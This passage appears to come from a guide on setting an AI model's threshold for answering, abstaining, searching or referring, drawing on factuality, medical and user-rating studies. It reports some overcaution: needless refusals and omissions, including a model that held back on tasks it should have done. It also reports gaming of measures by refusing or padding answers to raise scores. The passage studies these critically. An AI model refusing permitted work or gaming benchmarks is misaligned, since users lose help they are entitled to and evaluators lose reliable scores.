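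These losses are so large partly because the score mostly measured whether a claim resembled the retrieved pages, and a false claim on the right topic will also resemble them. The calibration sample was also small. With 30 graded answers and a 95% target, the rule picks the strictest of the 30 cut-offs, so one false claim with a high score can set the cut-off for every future answer. Results were better on trivia questions, where 51% of answers kept at least one claim at the 95% target.

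A stricter cut-off may not make the surviving claims more accurate. In an earlier experiment by Rehman and Yeh (2026), reported in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the share of GPT-4o-mini's remaining claims that were supported fell from 87% to 82% when the target was raised from 80% to 95%. The experiment counted 96% of the model's answers as meeting the standard, but 90% of them were empty.

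The guarantee also depends on the calibration data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, chose cut-offs using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from other models. The share of answers without false claims could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left more answers empty.

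### Measuring omissions

The omission rate is the share of the statements an answer should contain that it leaves out. Many tests of long answers ignore it and report only precision, the share of the claims given that are supported. If S is the number of supported claims, T the number of all claims and K the number that a full answer should have,

precision = S/T

recall = min(1, S/K).

Suppose K is 20. An answer with two claims, both true, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. An answer with 18 true claims and four false ones has a precision of 82% and a recall of 90%. Precision alone favors the short answer, but the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, favors the long one, 86% to 18%.

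Some measures reward a model for saying nothing. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that FActScore, a common test that uses biographies, treats refusals as fully supported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) re-tested five published methods of training models to be more factual, all on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With two exceptions on long answers, none made a significant improvement. One method shrank long answers to a single word. A model released by another method's developers scored better on SimpleQA because it declined most of the questions and the measure excluded the ones it declined.

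Counting supported claims can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model can pad its answers. One of the five methods rewarded supported claims whether or not they were relevant, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant ones. To measure omissions properly, testers need a list of what each answer should contain.

### Errors and omissions in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Panels of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model could therefore lose points for recommending a harmful action or for leaving out a necessary one.

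In results revised in 2026, following an AI system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so an assistant that always abstained would have been more dangerous than any system tested.

The share due to omissions is probably somewhat inflated. The automatic grader often counted advice as missing when an answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. In *IatroBench* (2026), another medical test, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for harm by omission and 0.09 for harm by commission. *IatroBench* had predicted a wide gap between the two for models with heavy safety training, so some of the omissions it recorded may be closer to safety refusals than to gaps in knowledge.

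The balance between errors and omissions also depends on the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat (*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, 2026). The table shows the share of required decisions that the models left out or got wrong.

| Stage of care | Left out | Wrong |
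|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Judging how far the cancer has spread | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Managing side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

A list of tests can be incomplete without containing anything false, but a model that judges how far a cancer has spread must choose a definite category, which almost always risks an error.

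Zhang and colleagues also varied the request while keeping the patient's records the same. An open-ended request lowered the score for decisions in all 30 models. A detailed checklist raised that score in 28 models but lowered the score for keeping to the patient's records in 28. In one case, the checklist led a model to add a useful grading of mouth sores but also to report an inflamed esophagus that nobody had confirmed. Asking for completeness therefore has partly the same effect as lowering the threshold for including a claim.

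### Stating doubt

An assistant can also give a doubtful answer with a warning, such as "I think it was 1994, but check". Suppose a plain correct answer is worth 1 and a plain false one costs 3. With a warning, a correct answer is worth only 0.7, because some readers spend time checking it or ignore it, and a false one costs 1, because many readers catch the mistake. If p is the chance of being right, the expected values are

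plain answer: p − 3(1 − p)

answer with a warning: 0.7p − (1 − p)

no answer: 0.

Answering with a warning is better than abstaining when p is above 1/1.7, or 59%, and a plain answer is better still when p is above 2/2.3, or 87%. Without the option of a warning, the threshold for answering would be 75%, so the warning replaces abstentions between 59% and 75% and plain answers between 75% and 87%.

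This gain disappears if readers ignore the warning or discount right and wrong answers equally. If a warning halves both the benefit and the harm, the break-even point stays at 75%, and above that a plain answer is better. A warning helps only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit, so readers must be more likely to reject a false answer than a true one. The nurse's checking lowered the penalty ratio for the same reason.

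The model also has to attach warnings to the answers that need them. Wu and colleagues write that models can't reliably signal their uncertainty. The confidence percentages that models give are often too high as well. A developer can use a calibrated score to choose the wording instead of leaving it to the model, for instance by adding a warning to every answer that scores between 59% and 87%.

Readers may not make good use of an answer even when it carries no warning. In a randomized trial, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for their cases, with or without help from GPT-5.4. The help improved the plans, but the physicians often left out GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions. If experts discard good advice given without a warning, a value of 0.7 for a correct answer with a warning may be too high.

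### When to search

A search works like a diagnostic test, so Pauker and Kassirer's two testing thresholds apply to it. Suppose again that a correct answer is worth 1 and a false one costs 3. A search costs 0.05 in waiting time and confirms 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. If it doesn't confirm the draft, the assistant abstains. The expected values are

searching first: 0.9p − 3 × 0.1(1 − p) − 0.05 = 1.2p − 0.35

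answering at once: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

1. Searching beats abstaining when 1.2p − 0.35 is above zero, so when p is above 0.35/1.2, or 29%.
2. Searching beats answering at once when 1.2p − 0.35 is greater than 4p − 3, so when p is below 2.65/2.8, or 95%.

The assistant should abstain when its draft answer has less than a 29% chance of being right, search when the chance is between 29% and 95%, and answer at once when it is above 95%. We can check the upper limit with likelihood ratios, which Boyles and colleagues use for meningitis tests. A failed search divides the odds that the draft is right by nine, so the odds must start above 27 to 1, or 96%, to stay above the answering threshold of 3 to 1. The penalty for searching lowers this limit to 95%.

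A more expensive or less reliable search is worth running over a narrower range.

| Correct drafts confirmed | Wrong drafts confirmed | Cost of search | Abstain below | Answer at once above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.05 | 29% | 95% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.30 | 50% | 86% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.05 | 59% | 85% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.30 | 75% | 75% |

In the last row the two limits meet, so the search is never worth more than the better of answering and abstaining.

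Even a good search can cause false assertions and needless refusals. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 drafts that are each 60% likely to be right. Without a search, it should withhold all of them. With the reliable search, it gives 540 correct answers but also makes 40 false assertions. If the drafts are instead 90% likely to be right, the assistant should give them all when it can't search. The search then removes 90 of the 100 false answers but causes 90 needless refusals. The search is worth running in both cases.

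A search may find the right answer as well as confirm or fail to confirm a draft, but these calculations leave out that possibility. If the reliable search, with its penalty of 0.05, also replaced half of the wrong drafts with correct ones, the lower limit would disappear, and the assistant should search even when it has no idea of the answer.

### What retrieval does in practice

Giving a model relevant documents usually helps. Chen and colleagues gave models the right Wikipedia pages for a set of lesser-known people. With the right page, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters described each person about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but a real search may not find that page. In Wu and colleagues' study, the four clinical tools that search medical sources had the lowest rates of severe error, although careful instructions from their developers may also have contributed.

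Models sometimes make claims that the sources they retrieve don't support. Rehman and Yeh report that, before filtering, 12% to 24% of the claims GPT-6 Luna made after searching were unsupported. Some of these may have been true or merely irrelevant. Retrieved sources can also be wrong or contradict each other, as in Hintsanen's test of GPT-4o.

Providing documents doesn't prevent needless refusals either. Nguyen and colleagues tested models on three question sets, and the models declined answerable questions most often on one that came with the necessary documents. The questions differed between sets, so the documents may not be the cause, but a developer who adds a search should measure refusals again.

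### Asking the user, or someone else

A clarifying question is useful when the assistant could answer if it knew what the user meant. Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and the medicine comes in two strengths. The assistant is 70% sure which one the user has, and once it knows, it will be right 95% of the time. If it answers for the more likely strength, it will be right about 67% of the time, and the expected value is −0.34. If it asks first, the expected value is 0.8, minus a penalty for the extra question. If the assistant is already 95% sure of the strength, answering at once has an expected value of 0.61, so asking is better only if the penalty is less than 0.19.

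A user who is asked a question may give up, and an assistant can easily ask too often. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a strict instruction to refuse or ask, it held back on many more of the tasks it should have carried out.

Whether to refer the user to a person depends on how often that person is right and how long the user has to wait. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a false answer scores −3, and waiting subtracts 0.2. If a specialist is right 95% of the time, a referral scores 0.6 on average, and the assistant should refer any question on which it is less than 90% sure. If the person is right only 80% of the time, a referral scores 0 on average.

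In the trial by Wu and colleagues, generalist physicians working on difficult medical cases scored lower, even with AI help, than many of the AI systems did alone. Referring these cases to a generalist would therefore not have improved the written advice by this measure. But the physicians and GPT-5.4 made different mistakes. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either did separately.

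An assistant can also send a draft to another model for review, which is quicker. Wu and colleagues found that this helped only when a strong model did the final review, and that combining models from different companies worked better than having one company's models review their own work.

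## Checking the threshold after release

A threshold that is right at release can become wrong later, even if the model doesn't change. Users may start asking harder questions, or get used to the assistant and stop checking what it tells them. The developer's records can also mislead, because they don't show how the assistant would have answered the questions it declined, and because users' ratings favor guessing.

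### When the questions change

Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a penalty ratio of 9, using questions on which 70% of drafts are correct. As in the original example, d' is 1.5, so the assistant gives 44% of its correct drafts and just under 5% of its wrong ones. New users then arrive with harder questions, and only 40% of drafts are correct. If the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, this is what happens to 1,000 questions:

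1. There are 400 correct drafts. The assistant gives 44% of them, or 176.
2. There are 600 wrong drafts. It gives just under 5% of them, or 30.
3. Of the 206 answers that users receive, 30 are wrong, which is 14%. Before the change, it was 15 out of 323, or 5%.

| | 70% of drafts correct | 40% correct, old threshold | 40% correct, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold c | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.74 |
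| Correct answers | 308 | 176 | 65 |
| False assertions | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| Coverage | 32% | 21% | 7% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers | 5% | 14% | 6% |
| Score if L is 9 | 175 | −91 | 30 |

With the old threshold, the assistant now does more harm than one that declines every question. Yet the developer may conclude that it has become too cautious, because coverage, which is easy to track without grading answers, has fallen from 32% to 21%. Lowering the threshold in response would increase the harm.

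Coverage can still serve as a warning. If the hit and false-alarm rates haven't changed, the new share of correct drafts is

(coverage − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate),

which here is (20.6% − 4.9%)/(44.0% − 4.9%), or 40%. But harder questions often reduce discrimination too, and then this estimate will be off. A sudden change in coverage is therefore a reason to grade some new answers. Two hundred are enough to detect a problem of this size, since an error rate of 14% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

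The remedy is to recalibrate the score and keep L the same. The overall odds that a draft is correct have fallen from 7:3 to 4:6, so the odds for each draft must be multiplied by 0.286. A draft that just reached the old cut-off had a 90% chance of being correct and now has a 72% chance. To get back to 90%, the developer has to raise the cut-off to about 97% on the old scale. Recalibration isn't necessary if the developer has already calibrated each subject separately and users have only moved from one subject to another.

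### Refused questions

An ordinary log doesn't show which refusals were needless. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they measure a test's accuracy, because doctors mostly carry out the definitive examination on patients who test positive. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans that look for cancer that has spread. A surgeon can take a biopsy of a bright spot on the scan, but has nowhere to take one from if the scan shows no spot.

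The resulting distortion is called partial verification bias, and it can be large. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it with an imaginary programme that screens 500 people for cancer.

| Scan | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

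Counting only the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and correctly cleared 35 of 60 healthy people, a specificity of 58%. A correction by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes estimates what biopsies would have found in everyone else:

1. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer. Applied to all 100 people with abnormal scans, that makes 67 cancers.
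2. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer. Applied to all 400 people with normal scans, that makes 50 cancers.
3. The scan therefore detected 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. It cleared 350 of 383 healthy people, a specificity of 91%.

According to the corrected figures, the scan misses many cancers and raises few false alarms, the reverse of what the uncorrected figures suggested. The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients for biopsy because they looked ill, the corrected figures will be wrong too. De Groot and colleagues then recommend more elaborate methods that use everything recorded about each patient, but no method can adjust for unrecorded reasons.

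The developer of an assistant can make the assumption true by choosing the questions at random. Unlike taking a biopsy from a healthy person, drafting an answer that no user will see does no harm. If a separate rule withholds drafts below a cut-off, the developer only has to store them. If the model itself declines, the developer can run a second pass to produce the drafts.

Suppose an assistant answers 6,000 questions in a month and declines 4,000. The developer grades a random 400 of the answers, of which 360 are right, and a random 100 of the drafts withheld when the assistant declined, of which 25 are right. Applying these rates to the whole month gives an estimated 5,400 correct answers, 600 false assertions, 1,000 needless refusals and 3,000 warranted abstentions.

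| | Graded cases only | Scaled up to all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 94% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 35% | 17% |
| Implied L | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The uncorrected figures make the assistant look more willing to answer than it is. A developer who chose an L of 1.7 and relied on these figures would raise a threshold that was already right.

With only 100 withheld drafts, the share that are right could be from 17% to 33%, so the true hit rate could be between 80% and 89%. Cronin and Vickers show that this uncertainty is much greater when missed cases are rare. If biopsies after a normal scan had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% rather than 57%. They also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

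The developer should also grade both samples in the same way. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a quick test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to have an X-ray, and those who tested negative were supposed to get a phone call about a week later. By mistake, 181 patients with negative results also had an X-ray. De Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the figures, and found that a negative result was right less often than the study had reported and less often than the target of 97%. The same kind of error could occur if experts grade an assistant's answers while an automatic grader checks the withheld drafts.

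Medical laboratories already check some of their negative results. The Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, requires laboratories that read cervical smears to re-examine at least 10% of the slides each technician called negative. They must choose the slides at random and include slides from patients at increased risk.

A hospital that rents an assistant may have no access to the withheld drafts. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) shows when an outsider can estimate the accuracy of those drafts from the answers alone. If every question has at least some chance of being answered, the answered questions can be used to estimate accuracy on similar ones that the system declined. If the system always declines a certain kind of question, its drafts on those questions could be arbitrarily bad, and no statistical method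 could detect it. In one of the paper's simulations, two classifiers were right 86% and 81% of the time when they answered. If they had answered everything, the first would still have been right 86% of the time, but the second only 74%.

Most assistants with a fixed cut-off don't meet this condition. The operator could ask the developer to release a few randomly chosen low-scoring answers, but any about drug doses should go to a grader rather than a nurse.

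### What users' ratings reward

Ratings are the easiest evidence for a developer to collect, but they are a poor guide to the threshold. Nahar and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in February 2026. They showed each of 599 American participants 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that appeared on the screen as if an AI system were typing them. The researchers had prepared all the answers beforehand with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had asked the models to make some of them false but believable.

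One group got nine true answers and nine false ones. One pair of groups got two refusals among their 18 responses, and another pair got four. The rest of their responses were half true and half false. In each pair, one group was told only that the system was unable to answer, while the other was also given a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

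| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

The participants rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 on a five-point scale and false answers at about 3.1, yet every group preferred a false answer to a refusal by more than a point.

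Giving a reason made rare refusals more acceptable, but they were still much less acceptable than a false answer. When there were four refusals, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Even with reasons, two refusals slightly lowered average satisfaction across all 18 responses, from 3.38 to 3.21.

If satisfaction measured what an answer is worth, the penalty ratio L implied by these ratings would be the drop from a refusal to a false answer, divided by the rise from a refusal to a true one. With four unexplained refusals, that is (1.24 − 3.03)/(3.75 − 1.24), or about −0.7. A negative L means the assistant should give every draft, including those it knows to be wrong. A developer who tuned the threshold to maximize ratings would therefore get an assistant that never abstains. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such preferences could have the same effect.

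The participants' opinions of the system as a whole were more forgiving and didn't differ significantly between the five groups. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, as measured by a short questionnaire. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others, and were worse than other participants at telling true answers from false ones.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that an assistant's answers gain credibility when it sometimes admits ignorance. Participants rated the answers as equally accurate whether or not the system ever refused. But exactly half of the answers in every group were false, so the answers from systems that refused were no more accurate than those from the one that didn't. The experiment can't show whether people would notice, over months of use, that a cautious assistant's answers are more reliable.

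The participants in Nahar and colleagues' study had nothing at stake, hadn't chosen the questions, and couldn't ask follow-ups or look anything up. The study also left out obscure topics, where people might be more understanding of a refusal. Its results are good evidence about the ratings users give on the spot, but they provide little evidence about which response would have served them better.

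Rising satisfaction is a warning sign when the share of wrong answers is also rising. Developers can still use ratings to choose between wordings of a refusal, because that choice doesn't involve the threshold. Graded answers and records of what happened to users are much better evidence than ratings for checking the threshold.

### How people adapt to refusals and errors

Over time, people change how they use a system according to how often it has been wrong. Most of the research concerns alarms in cockpits, control rooms and cars. It distinguishes compliance, which means acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as accepting the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well.

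An assistant's refusal or warning is like an alarm, and a plain answer, given without a warning, is like the alarm staying silent. A needless refusal is therefore like a false alarm, and a false assertion is like a danger the alarm missed. Users comply with the alarm when they accept that the assistant doesn't know and look elsewhere. They rely on the assistant when they use a plain answer without checking it.

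Too many false alarms tend to reduce compliance. Designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, so most alarms are false. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators then trust the alarms less, react more slowly and ignore more of them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. But the evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable. Some earlier driving studies had found similar compliance at different rates of false alarms.

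Very reliable automation creates the opposite problem. People who monitor it are more likely to become complacent and check it too seldom, as *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* explains. In one experiment it describes, people caught more of a system's failures when the system failed more often. Even then, they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

If the same is true of assistants, the harm of a false assertion depends partly on how rare false assertions are. The nurse in the earlier example noticed 80% of wrong doses. Suppose the developer reduces wrong doses from 20 per 1,000 to 10, and after some months the nurse notices only half of the wrong doses. The nurse used to act on four wrong doses per 1,000 and now acts on five. L has risen from about 100 to about 250, so the right threshold has risen from 99.0% to 99.6%. These numbers are invented, and with a smaller drop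 in checking, patients could be better off than before. But a developer who assumed that users would keep checking as carefully would overestimate the benefit of reducing errors.

The comparison with alarms is weaker for refusals. An operator who responds to a false alarm usually finds out that it was false, but a user seldom learns that a refusal was needless. Users can also stop asking about subjects on which the assistant keeps refusing, whereas a driver can't choose which hazards to meet. Coverage would then rise and the developer would see fewer needless refusals, even though the assistant had not improved.

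Developers can look for both effects. If users increasingly repeat a refused question or tell the assistant to guess, they are probably no longer taking its refusals seriously. If they open the linked sources less often, they may be relying on the assistant more, though they may also have learned which answers are safe. An organization that employs people to review an assistant's answers can insert known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. In experiments where people watched for rare signals, adding artificial signals that resembled the real ones also helped them stay alert. Planting errors in answers that reach the public would do harm.

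### A monitoring schedule

The intervals and sample sizes below are a reasonable starting point for an assistant that gets thousands of questions a month.

| When | What to sample | What to report together |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | All questions, without grading | Coverage in each subject, safety refusals, and how often users repeat a refused question |
| Every month | 300 answers and 300 withheld drafts, chosen at random, with extra ones from the most dangerous subjects | Coverage, the share of answers that are wrong, the share of refusals that are needless, and the implied L |
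| Before a change of model, prompt or search tool | The same new questions, put to the old and new versions | The monthly figures for both versions |
| Every six months | Incident records and a study of what users do | How often users check answers, what they do after a refusal, and what each error costs |

The monthly rates should be read together because improving any one of them can worsen another. If the developer adds extra cases from dangerous subjects, it has to weight each subject's results by that subject's real share of questions before calculating the overall figures. Questions with no answer need a separate false-alarm rate, as before release.

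Monitoring produces false alarms. A developer who tracks coverage in ten subjects every week, and investigates whenever a figure falls outside its normal 95% range, will have about 26 false alarms a year. As with hospital alerts, staff who receive too many false alarms may stop looking at any of the alarms. Waiting for two unusual weeks in a row cuts the number to about one a year, but delays the response to a real change by a week.

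Most changes that monitoring reveals call for a new cut-off rather than a new L. If the questions have become harder or a new model's scores mean something different, each error still does the same harm, so the developer only needs to recalibrate. Falling satisfaction is not a reason to change L either.

L needs another look when the consequences of an error change. This can happen when a different group of people starts using the assistant, when users check its answers much less than they did, or when an incident reveals a harm that nobody had counted. A price change can also have this effect. In the retailer's case, a false answer cost €10 and a phone call €4. If the price of a call rises to €8, L falls from 1.5 to 0.25, and the assistant should answer when it is at least 20% sure instead of 60%.
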